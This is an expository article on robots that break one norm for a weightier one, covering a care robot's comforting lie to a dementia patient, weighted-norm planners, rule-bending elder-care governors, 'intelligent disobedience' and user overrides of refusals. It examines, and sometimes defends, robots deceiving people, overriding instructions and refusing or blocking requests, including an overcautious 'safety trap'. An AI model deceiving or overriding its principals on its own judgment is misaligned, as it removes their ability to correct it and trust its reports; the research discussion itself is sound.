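# Justified Norm Violations by Robots and How People Judge Them

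## What counts as a justified norm violation

A norm violation is justified when someone breaks one rule of conduct because a more important rule requires it in that situation. Nurses, drivers and colleagues often do this, usually without anyone commenting. Robots that work in homes, in hospitals or on public roads face the same situations. Roboticists and psychologists study how a robot might choose between rules and how people judge it afterwards.

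*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on one such situation. Participants read a vignette, a short written scenario, about a robot that assists Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. The robot does household chores and some basic medical work, such as monitoring her mood and vital signs. Maria asks when her husband Steven will be home. He died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering it. The truth may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores the question, she will probably ask again, and it cannot call her doctor every time. The robot tells her that Steven will be home soon. On average, participants approved of the lie.

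*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that other members do the same. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do demand it of each other. Norms also differ from values such as fairness or dignity because norms are tied to a context, while values bear on many actions in many settings. On this account, honesty in general is a value, while "answer a patient's questions truthfully" is a norm.

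In a norm conflict, every available action violates at least one norm. If the robot tells Maria the truth, it breaks the norm against causing a patient needless distress. If it lies, it breaks the norm of honesty. If it stays silent, it breaks the norm that carers answer patients' questions, and it only delays the choice. As Rosero and colleagues point out, the main way to resolve a conflict is to keep the more important norm and violate the other, which may lead to disapproval or a loss of trust. The violated norm still applies afterwards. Even if the robot lies this time, Maria's family still expects carers to tell the truth, and will expect the robot to do so tomorrow when Maria asks whether she has taken her tablets.

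Maria's case may not be a conflict in this strict sense. The vignette rules out staying silent and calling the doctor, but it does not rule out changing the subject. The robot could have asked Maria how she and Steven met. If that would have calmed her without deceiving her, the robot could have satisfied both norms and did not need to lie. Anyone who claims that a violation was justified is therefore also claiming that the agent could not have satisfied both norms, and an observer who knows only what the robot did cannot easily check that.

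Honesty is the standing norm in this case, the one that ordinarily governs the robot's behaviour. Sparing Maria distress is the superseding norm, the weightier one that the robot breaks the standing norm to follow. People do the same when they praise the new haircut of a friend who has been depressed lately. "Weightier" has a fairly definite meaning here, because communities demand some norms more strongly than others. English has words for these degrees, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on their order.

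### Instructions as norms

The principal is the person or organization the robot acts for and whose instructions it should follow. In Maria's home, that could be Maria, her relatives or a health service; the vignette leaves this open. If Maria is the principal, the robot has deceived the person it serves. If her relatives are, and they have told the robot always to answer her truthfully, the lie also breaks an instruction. A deviation is any departure from the robot's instructions or rules, whether or not it is justified.

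A single owner's instruction gets its force from a more general norm that an assistant carries out the legitimate instructions of the person it works for. The submission draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) allows that the "instruction" in its definition of a norm can be one person literally instructing another, but the definition also requires that a community follow the instruction and demand it. No community does this for one owner's instruction to clean the kitchen before noon, but a community does follow and demand the general norm. The owner's instruction specifies what that norm requires of the assistant that morning.

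Some robot designs already treat an assigned task as one norm among several, so other norms can outweigh it. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that has a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm, each with a positive number representing its importance. If a designer instead placed the principal's instructions above everything else, the robot would never face this kind of conflict, because the instructions would always take priority.

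Breaking an instruction is riskier when the instruction is itself a safeguard. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle asks what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor is not available to approve it. The standing norm is to wait for approval. The need to relieve pain might supersede that norm, but the approval rule presumably exists to protect patients who are in pain and asking for more medication.

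### Malfunctions, exceptions, excuses and apologies

A justified norm violation is always intentional. Suppose the robot gave Maria the same false answer only because nobody had updated its records, which still listed Steven as alive. That would be a malfunction, because the robot would not have given up honesty for the sake of anything else. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people who believe an agent acted intentionally consider its reasons, and they blame it least when those reasons justify the act. People who believe it acted unintentionally ask whether it should have prevented the event and whether it could have. In the case of the outdated records, those questions apply to whoever had the job of updating them.

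Acting on an exception built into a rule does not violate the rule. If a care service had written "answer truthfully, except when a patient with dementia asks after a dead relative", the robot would not have broken its rule by lying. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, treats self-defence as an established permission of this kind. A sceptic could reply that every justified violation is an exception that nobody has written down yet. This objection has some merit, because norms are closely tied to context. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene. Communities also change which cases count as exceptions, and a care service that hears of enough kind lies may one day write the exception into its rule.

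The distinction between an exception and a justified violation still matters for robots because different parties make the decision. The people responsible for a rule grant exceptions in advance, but in a justified violation the robot decides on the spot that it must break the rule, and it must justify that decision to someone.

*Situational dependence and blame's arrow* (2024) states the standard philosophical view that people with an excuse, such as "I could not help it," may have acted wrongly but are less blameworthy for it, or not blameworthy at all. Brink and Nelkin (2024) describe blame and excuse as inversely related. Maria's robot would have an excuse if a network fault had left it with one stock reply, as would a father who stepped on his daughter's foot in the dark. An agent who offers a justification admits acting deliberately but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances.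 Malle gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter while plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. He could have stopped at any moment, but he was right to go on.

Finally, to apologise is to admit fault and ask for the relationship to continue. Experimenters who study how robots regain trust treat apology as a separate response. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares it with denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and *I Don't Believe You* (2019) compares it with denial after a robot has broken a player's trust in a competitive game. A robot can also apologise for an act and justify it at the same time. If it says "I am sorry that I misled you, but I did not want you to grieve again", it apologises for breaking one norm and defends the act by appealing to another that it kept.

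### Explaining an act and justifying it

An explanation is any statement of why the agent acted as it did. Maria's daughter overhears the conversation and asks the robot about it. It could reply:

- "I said that Steven would be home soon because I predicted that this answer would stop her asking."
- "I said that Steven would be home soon because news of his death would have hurt her again, and a carer should not cause a patient needless pain."

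Both sentences may be true of the same act. The first gives the robot's aim but leaves the daughter to decide whether that aim was decent, and she may well think the robot lied for convenience. The second is a justification, an explanation that defends the act by naming the norm or value it upheld. In the experiments of *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, justifications reduced disapproval more than mere explanations did.

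A robot can offer a justification for an act that is not justified. The norm it cites may matter less than the one it broke, or a less objectionable option may have existed. The cited norm may also have played no part in producing the act, and the robot's software may have composed the justification afterwards. According to Malle, a justification can soften other people's blame only if it is acceptable to the community, meaning that it upholds important norms or at least has credible good consequences for others. Because this condition concerns what listeners will accept, a false statement can meet it.

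### What the experiments measure

Participants in studies of robots that break norms are asked for several different judgments, and a result for one judgment may not hold for the others.

| Measure | Typical question | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | May the robot lie to Maria? | A possible act, usually before it happens |
| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong to lie to her? | An intentional act that has happened |
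| Blame | How much blame does the robot deserve? | The agent, in view of its reasons and what it could have prevented |
| Approval | How far do you approve or disapprove of what the robot did? | The behaviour, on a scale from negative to positive |
| Perceived trustworthiness | How reliable, competent, sincere or principled is the robot? | The agent, across future situations |

An experiment reported by Malle suggests that people don't treat "morally wrong" and "impermissible" as the same judgment. It used a trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several. Of the participants asked whether diverting the train was permissible, 65% said it was. The others were told that the person had diverted the train and were asked whether this was morally wrong. If the two terms meant the same thing, about 35% of this second group should have called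 it wrong, but 49% did. Other studies in the same review, however, found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that their wording and rating scales blurred the difference.

Blame judgments draw on the most information. Blame is moral criticism of an agent for an act, and it depends on the agent's reasons and on what the agent could and should have done instead. It is a natural measure for justified violations because a good reason can lower it even when people still think the agent broke a norm. By contrast, people rarely consider the agent's reasons when they judge whether an act is permissible.

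Approval is a less specific measure. Rosero and colleagues used a slider from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve), with a neutral midpoint. A participant who gives a rating of +20 may think that the lie was right, or that it was a bad act with a good outcome, and the rating doesn't show which.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) developed a questionnaire for perceived trustworthiness, meaning how able, well-meaning and principled people think an agent is. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the sixteen items of one version. Half concern performance, including "predictable" and "competent", and the rest concern moral trust, including "candid" and "has integrity".

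On a questionnaire of this kind, a person can blame an agent for an act and still trust it, because blame is a judgement of one past act and trust is a prediction about many others. Suppose that Maria's daughter thinks nobody should ever lie to her mother. She blames the robot for the lie and marks it down on "candid". But she also thinks it recognised the danger of distress and acted out of concern for her mother, so she rates it highly on "competent" and "principled" and continues to leave her mother in its care. Her brother might do the reverse. He doesn't blame the robot, but he wonders what else it says to keep people calm and starts counting the tablets himself.

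Studies of how people judge other people also find that judgments of an act can differ from judgments of character. In one study Malle cites, participants considered stealing a dead chicken more immoral than having sex with one, but they took the second act as a stronger sign of a bad or abnormal character.

### Declining an instruction and doing what is forbidden

A robot can violate a prescription by not doing something it was told to do, or a prohibition by doing something it was told not to do. If Maria's son tells the robot to remind her every morning that Steven is dead, and it refuses, it violates a prescription. If he tells it never to give her a sedative without his consent, and it gives her one during a panic, it violates a prohibition. Either violation can be justified, but only by a norm that supersedes the one violated.

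Refusing a task and doing something forbidden leave the principal in different positions, though. If the robot openly refuses, the son can still argue with it or remind his mother himself. With the sedative, he learns of the decision too late to reverse it. The difference is smaller when time is short, since a robot that declines to call an ambulance may do more harm than most forbidden acts would. It is also smaller when the robot leaves the task undone without telling anyone, because the principal then has no chance to step in.

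People may expect a robot to have a stronger reason for acting against a prohibition than for refusing a command. In the trolley experiment, 49% of participants called it wrong to divert the train, but only 15% called it wrong to leave the train alone, although more people die that way. No one in that dilemma was following or refusing an order, so the figures at most hint at this difference.

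## How a robot can decide that one norm outweighs another

A robot that breaks one norm for the sake of another has to compare the two. Its designers can give each norm a number, rank the norms in a fixed order, store the opinions of experienced carers, or have the robot check each instruction against a standing goal such as its user's safety. Researchers have developed versions of all four methods, mostly on paper or in simulation. Each method requires somebody to judge which norm matters more, and the effects of a wrong judgment depend on the design.

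### Adding up the cost of violations

Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz gave the vacuum-cleaning robot in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not injuring people or letting them come to harm.

Each norm is also a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The cleaning norm is "the rooms are always clean", and the norm about interrupting is roughly "do not talk until the person has stopped talking". Each formula is either true or false of a whole sequence of events, so a program can check whether a plan would keep the norm.

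The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Earlier planning methods looked for the plan most likely to satisfy every formula. They fail when norms conflict, because every plan then has zero probability of satisfying all the formulas, so a good plan gets the same score as a terrible one. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, also fails when norms conflict, because two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory.

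Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm for a time, at a price. At each time step the robot chooses an action and also chooses, for every norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Each suspended norm adds its weight to the cost of the plan. Later violations count for slightly less, because the robot multiplies the cost at step t by 0.99 to the power t:

Violation cost = sum over all steps t of 0.99^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

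The robot then follows the plan with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated case, it encounters a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. Waiting leaves the room dirty for three steps, at a total cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming the puddle would have a cost of 200, so the robot waits and resumes its cleaning duty once the floor is dry.

The most complicated case involves all four norms. Broken glass lies on the floor of one room, and a person in the next room is talking on the phone. The glass will injure the person if they walk in, and it will damage the robot if the robot vacuums it up. The robot can also go next door and warn the person, which would probably interrupt the call. It chooses to warn them and then leaves the glass where it is. The cost of this plan is

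5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

- The 5 is the weight of the norm against interrupting.
- The 0.99 is the discount for one time step, which the robot needs to reach the person.
- The 0.8 is the probability that the person is still on the phone when it arrives.
- The last term is the price of suspending the cleaning norm, with its weight of 1, for ever. The series 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on adds up to 100.

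Vacuuming the glass would have a cost of 200. Ignoring it has an expected injury cost of about 1,000 in the first step alone, because there is a 0.2 chance that the call ends and a 0.125 chance that the person then changes rooms (0.2 × 0.125 × 40,000). Kasenberg and Scheutz give at least 5,001 for a single step, which is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the person walks in. They carry that figure over from a similar case without a phone call, and it is too high for the first moments of this one, because the person stays in the room during the call. With either figure, warning the person has by far the lowest expected cost.

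Most people would probably agree with that choice, but it depends heavily on the discount applied to future costs, which has little to do with anyone's moral views. The dirty floor accounts for 100 of the total cost of 103.96. The weight on interrupting could rise from 5 to 126 before warning cost more than vacuuming, but a small change in the discount reverses the choice. At 0.995 instead of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor costs 200, the warning plan costs about 204, and the robot damages itself by vacuuming up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the discount to keep the total finite, and they call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They also consider using the average cost per step, but then a temporary violation would not matter at all.

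The designers chose the weights themselves, and the method doesn't test them. If they had set the weight on injury far too low, the robot would have protected itself and left the glass for someone to step on. The robot's model of the world can also be wrong. The method assumes that the model gives the correct probability of each outcome, and it compares only the plans that the model contains. Comparing plans partly addresses the worry that Maria's robot may have overlooked a way to calm her without lying. If the model includes warning people, the planner will find that option and the robot will leave the glass alone. In another simulated case, the robot has no way to warn anyone, so it vacuums up the glass despite the damage. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

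### Justifying the decision from the same rules

Because the norms are explicit, a program can also use them to answer questions about what the robot did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents such a system and demonstrates it with a simulated shopping robot. The robot's user wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it is physically able to leave with both without paying for both.

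The shopping robot has a rule against leaving the shop with anything it has not bought, and a lower-priority rule to leave with as many of the wanted items as possible. Rules of equal priority trade off against each other by weight, much as the vacuum robot's norms do, but a lower-priority rule can never outweigh a higher-priority one, so no amount of successful shopping can make up for a theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind because the norm against stealing prevents it from doing everything its user wanted.

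When the user asks why, the system imagines another course of events in which the robot did what the question implies it should have done. It works out which rules that course would have broken and compares the two. The answer depends on the result:

- The question may rest on a mistake. Asked why it bought nothing, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
- The alternative may have been impossible. The robot could not have bought both items, and says so.
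- The alternative may have been just as good. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot admits that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.
- The alternative may have been worse. Asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot says that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user presses it, it describes paying for the watch and walking out with the glasses unpaid for, and says that this is worse than leaving without the watch.

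Only the last of these answers is a justification. The answer about the glasses is still candid, because no norm favoured them over the watch and the robot doesn't claim that one did.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the system's answers on 89 people recruited online. They compared these answers with vague replies they wrote themselves, such as that the alternative "would have broken more important rules", and with replies that inserted the raw logical formulas into sentences. Participants found the system's answers easier to understand than either other kind of reply, and felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot's ability to obey norms more with the system's answers than with the raw formulas. The difference in trust between the system's answers and the vague replies fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060), so this experiment gives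 only weak evidence that spelling out the norm leads people to trust the robot more than alluding to one does.

The designers chose the priorities, and the system does not question them. It assumes that the robot has acted as well as possible by its own rules, so it never concludes that the alternative would have been better. If someone had entered the two priorities the wrong way round, the robot would have taken both items, paid for one, and explained that going home without the watch was worse than stealing it. The user would be appalled, but could tell from the explanation that the priorities needed to be swapped.

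That benefit depends on the explanation coming from the rules that produced the act. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz object to having a system act first and something else construct a reason afterwards. They see this as increasingly common in work on opaque systems such as deep neural networks, where an "interpretation" only approximates what happened inside. In their view, a social robot has to account for its actions to the people around it by citing the norms that actually determined what it did. If a fault makes a robot interrupt every phone call it hears, but its explanation is that there was broken glass on the floor, its owner will check the floor instead of the software.

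Arnold and colleagues want a robot's explanations to be accurate about how it came to act, what purpose the act served, and which norms it recognized as it acted. The vacuum robot could do all three. Its planner rated warning the person as the best option, the warning was meant to keep them away from the glass, and the norm against injury outweighed the norm against interrupting. A robot that learned its behaviour from examples and has no written norms would have trouble saying accurately which norms it recognized, however fluent its explanations were. A robot can also meet this standard and still make the wrong decision, as the shoplifting robot would.

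### Bending rules in elder care

It is hard to write down in advance every rule and weight that a care robot will need, so Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur start with a few simple rules and let the robot set one aside when experienced carers would do so. They call this pro-social rule bending, after a term from research on employees who break workplace rules to help someone. An "ethical governor" makes the decision. It is a layer of software that reviews the robot's possible actions and recommends some of them.

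Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, tried the governor on a medication dilemma. A robot reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine. The resident puts the reminder off once and then acknowledges it, but the robot sees that the resident has not taken the medicine. It has three options:

1. It can report the missed dose to a care worker elsewhere, who can act quickly. This protects the resident's health but overrides the resident's apparent choice.
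2. It can record the missed dose and reset its timer. A care worker reviews the records several times a week, so this respects the choice but may leave a health problem for days.
3. It can remind the resident again. This leaves the choice open and still encourages the resident to take the medicine, but if the robot does it for ever, the result is much the same as recording the dose and doing nothing.

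The governor has two fixed rules. The robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report a dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. The second rule requires the robot to report straight away, so recording the dose or reminding the resident again bends it.

To see whether bending the norm is acceptable, the governor first scores each option for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing. On autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, recording the dose scores 0.5 and reporting it scores −0.7, while each further reminder lowers the score by another 0.1. The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has already missed. The governor then searches a case base for the three earlier situations most like the present one. Each situation in the case base comes with an opinion from a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder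 care.

Finally, the governor checks the robot's character, which consists of settings for how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing and how much risk it will take. If the practitioner approves of bending a rule for the sake of autonomy, the autonomy score must be high enough, and a higher autonomy setting lowers the score required. The wellbeing score must also stay above a minimum, which is −0.1 for a wellbeing setting of 9 and −0.7 for a setting of 3. The risk must stay under a limit. The governor bends the rule only if the case base supports doing so and all of these tests are passed.

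Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four characters in six versions of the dilemma. In every version, the resident kept acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine. In the table, "at once" means after the first reminder that the resident acknowledged but did not act on.

| Medicine and doses already missed | Practitioner's opinion | High autonomy, low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate settings | High wellbeing, high risk |
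|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (e.g. painkiller), none | Record after further reminders | Keeps reminding | Records after further reminders | Records after further reminders | Reports after a further reminder |
| Minor, two | Record after further reminders | Keeps reminding | Records after one further reminder | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure medicine, none | Report after further reminders | Reports after further reminders | Reports after further reminders | Reports after further reminders | Reports at once |
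| Blood-pressure medicine, two; insulin, none or two | Report at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

The settings change a robot's behavior only where the practitioner thought it could vary. When the medicine was insulin, even the robots that put autonomy first reported the missed dose immediately. With a painkiller, the settings sometimes left a robot stuck. After two missed doses, the robot with moderate settings kept asking, because recording the dose would reduce wellbeing too much and reporting it would reduce autonomy too much.

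Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the robot with moderate settings that kept asking about the painkiller. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so high ratings partly reflect that a robot behaved in character. When the resident had missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, for example, all four robots did the same thing, yet one ethicist rated them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The lower ratings went to the robots that put autonomy first, because this ethicist expected them to defend the resident's choice even against the expert's opinion. An evaluation of this kind can't establish whether a robot's character suited the resident.

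In an earlier study, *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a resident who tells a monitoring robot not to follow them into the bathroom. Visits last ten minutes on average. In one run, the resident never came out. The rule-bending robot went in almost two hours before a robot that simply added up benefits and harms, while a robot that followed its rules strictly waited outside forever. In another run, the resident was fine and just took twenty minutes. The rule-bending robot couldn't see through the door to tell the two situations apart, so it went in at exactly the same moment as before, unnecessarily disobeying the resident. Whoever sets up a robot like this is choosing how many unnecessary intrusions to accept for each rescue.

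The governor's designers write its rules and scoring formulas, a practitioner supplies the opinions, and the care facility chooses the character. A mistake in the character settings does limited harm because they cannot override a rule that the practitioner upholds. Staff can find a wrong opinion because the governor logs which stored cases influenced each decision, and they can then correct the case or add new ones. Errors in the scores are easier to miss. For example, recording a missed dose gets a good score for autonomy because the formula assumes that the resident meant to skip it. Someone like Maria may have forgotten the dose, in which case she made no choice for the robot to respect.

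### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to obey their handlers, but they also learn to refuse a command to step in front of a car. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021), Mirsky and Stone proposed building a robot that could do the same, and used the challenge to work out what such "intelligent disobedience" requires. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes the process in five stages. A guide robot whose handler asks it to take the next turn would go through them like this:

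1. Global objectives. The robot has a standing goal of keeping its handler safe.
2. Local objectives. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, which is to take the next turn on the way to some destination.
3. Plan recognition. It infers the route that the handler has in mind.
4. Consistency check. It notices that the turn itself is safe but that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely use.
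5. Mediation. It suggests another route, asks what the handler wants to do, or, if necessary, refuses.

Earlier work on rejecting commands focused on whether a robot should carry out its current instruction. Mirsky's guide robot looks ahead to the rest of the plan, so it can object while there is still time to discuss the route. Intelligent disobedience does not require anyone to be in danger. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, give the example of a smart cane that directs its user away from a blocked path. The cane departs from the user's instruction only to get the user where they want to go. A robot that made a detour to collect research data for someone else would not count as intelligently disobedient, because it would not be acting for its handler.

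Mirsky also sets out six levels of agency, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, with an example of disobedience at each.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Follow a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1: support | Make suggestions for a person to accept or reject | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
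| 2: occasional autonomy | Do well-defined parts of a task alone | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning when a small animal is in its path |
| 3: limited autonomy | Act alone in some conditions and hand control back in others | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | Act alone within limits, with people able to override it | A warehouse robot goes through a forbidden zone in an emergency |
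| 5: full autonomy | Act alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

The levels describe how much freedom an agent has, not whether it has a good reason to disobey. The farm system abandons its mission, but no norm in the example requires this, so it deviates without a justification. The grammar checker doesn't quite fit its level, since a tool that only makes suggestions should leave the final decision to the user.

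Intelligent disobedience doesn't require numerical weights, but designers must still rank standing goals above momentary instructions and decide how much danger justifies intervening. Mirsky wants human developers to keep control of those thresholds and recommends starting with settings such as guide robots, where robot and user can be assumed to share goals. Even with the right ranking, a robot that misreads its handler's plan may object to a crossing the handler never meant to use.

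Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the guide-dog situation as a mathematical game, which makes the thresholds easier to examine. A leader proposes an action, and a follower obeys or disobeys. The follower knows which actions are harmful, while the leader knows only which lead straight to the goal. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for either blocking a harmless action or obeying a harmful one. In a single round, a follower with perfect knowledge does best by blocking the harmful actions and obeying the rest.

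A real guide robot would have to estimate the probability p that an action will cause harm. With the same payoffs, blocking the action has an expected payoff of 2p − 1 in a single round and obeying has one of −p, so the robot should disobey only if p is greater than one third. It would lead its handler into the road if it estimated a one-in-four risk of an accident. If the payoff for letting harm happen were −100 instead of −1, the threshold would drop to about 1%, and the robot would refuse many more safe crossings.

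The payoffs can also reward the robot when its handler makes no progress, because the robot, as the follower, earns points for preventing harm but none for reaching the goal. It can therefore keep earning points in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations with no way to the goal, where it can block harmful proposals indefinitely. They argue that a leader who keeps proposing actions that lead to the goal can avoid such traps whenever the goal is reachable. But they assume that the follower never makes mistakes. A fallible follower that stays in a trap long enough may eventually let a harmful action through.

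### Letting a person overrule the robot

If the weights a robot gives to norms may be wrong, perhaps someone should be able to overrule it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should give its reasons whenever it refuses a command, and that those reasons should determine whether the user can insist. They have the robot check first whether a task is possible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it would disrupt more important work.

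Under their scheme, the user can overrule a refusal that protects only the user. A surgeon, for example, could insist on a risky procedure that a medical robot had declined to assist. The user cannot overrule a refusal that protects other people, such as workers near an industrial robot, because those people have not agreed to the risk. If the robot refuses in order to protect itself or its schedule, the user can insist in an emergency. If it refuses because the task is illegal or unethical, the user can insist after a dialogue about the norm, as long as they understand the violation and accept liability for it.

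The rule for unethical tasks is hard to reconcile with the rule about protecting other people. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. Its owner could apparently make it send them by accepting liability, even though the recipients, like the factory workers, haven't agreed to the risk. Accepting liability may help compensate victims afterwards, but it doesn't give the owner the right to expose them to fraud.

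An override also helps only when the user knows there is a decision to overrule. A vacuum robot that gave too little weight to human injury would carry on past the broken glass, and nobody would know it had made a decision.

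## What a robot's justification does to blame and trust

Maria's daughter cannot overrule a lie the robot has already told, but she can blame the robot for it and decide whether to leave her mother in its care. The reasons the robot gives her could affect both.

### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the questions that people work through before they blame anyone. They call their account the path model, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next. On this model, the daughter would go through these steps after overhearing the robot:

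1. She notices that an event has violated a norm. Her mother has heard something false.
2. She looks for an agent who caused the event. Without one she might be angry or sad, but she would have nobody to blame.
3. She judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If it did not, as with the outdated records, she asks about prevention instead of reasons.
4. If the robot did act intentionally, she considers its reasons. She blames it least if they justify the lie and most if they do not.

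When people judge blame, they skip a question if they already know the answer. People who hear about a school shooting, for example, don't ask whether the attacker's reasons might justify it.

Reasons can also increase blame. According to Malle and colleagues, the typical justifying reasons are a wish to serve a greater good and a belief that one is under threat. Selfish and vengeful reasons make an act look worse, and so do reasons that involve a further violation, as when someone steals money to buy drugs. A robot may therefore be blamed more if it explains itself candidly than if it says nothing. For example, the daughter will probably blame the robot more if it tells her that it lied because her mother's questions were holding up the vacuuming.

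Whether a reason counts as good depends on the community's norms, the listener's ideology, and the agent's status and role. The daughter might accept "I wanted to spare her" from a nurse but not from a household robot, if she thinks deciding when to lie isn't part of the robot's job. Children learn to take justifications into account gradually, between about ages five and nine, because there are so many kinds of reason to learn.

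People look for reasons for an agent's actions even when the agent offers none. If the daughter has already guessed that the robot wanted to spare her mother, a justification only confirms her guess and should not make her blame the robot much less. A justification should help most when an act looks callous or puzzling.

The path model also suggests how a justification could affect trust. Reasons reveal what an agent wants, believes and cares about, and people use them to anticipate what it will do next. What they anticipate does not always favour the agent. When the robot tells the daughter that the truth would have hurt Maria, she learns that it tries to prevent her mother's distress, but also that it will probably lie again when the truth is painful.

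Malle and colleagues point out that people can call an act "just wrong" without being able to say why, but that it is socially unacceptable to insist that someone deserves blame without offering grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (2022) traces this demand for grounds to the harm blame can do to the critic and the community as well as to the person at fault. Once the robot has given a decent reason for its lie, a daughter who blames it in front of her brother has to explain why the reason was not good enough, but she can still call the lie wrong without addressing that reason.

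Most of the evidence behind the model comes from people judging other people. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, participants recalled an occasion when someone had harmed them. They blamed the person more when the harm was severe, seemed intentional or lacked a justification. In another, being left out when others shared information bothered people less if there was a good reason for it.

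The model has a further condition that matters for robots, since it applies only to agents that can understand and remember norms and control their behaviour accordingly. This is why people do not blame infants. If the daughter thinks of the robot as an appliance that talks, she may never consider its reasons. Such differences in how people see robots may help explain why attempts to repair trust in robots have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that some repairs may work better on people who believe that robots have intentions. Justification is probably one of these repairs, since reasons matter only for intentional acts.

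Other psychologists doubt that people weigh reasons so evenly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people evaluate a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. On his account, a daughter who is already appalled would look for flaws in the robot's justification. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly, and that both depend on thoughts about what might have happened instead. The daughter could hear the justification, wonder why the robot did not change the subject, and blame it for not doing so.

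### The justification experiments

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Elizabeth Phillips and Bertram Malle report three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, that compared justifications with mere explanations of a robot's norm violation. Justifications reduced disapproval more and did more to restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness. They replicated and generalized this result across the experiments.

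The effect also appeared when participants morally disagreed with the robot's action. This matters because some people will think the robot chose the wrong norm whichever one it keeps, and justifications would be of little use if they worked only on people who already agreed with it.

A justification can improve how someone judges a robot even if it does not convince them. Suppose Maria's daughter still ranks honesty above comfort after hearing the robot's reason. She has nevertheless learned that the robot recognised both norms, compared them, and was trying to protect her mother. She can think it compared them badly and still be relieved that it did not lie for convenience.

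The result also bears on the dispute about how people weigh reasons. If people who disapprove of an act reviewed the evidence only to confirm their blame, as the strongest form of Alicke's account might suggest, the justification should not have lowered blame among participants who disagreed with the robot. Some bias may still have remained. An experimenter could measure it by testing whether the same justification lowers blame less among people who disagree with the robot than among those who agree.

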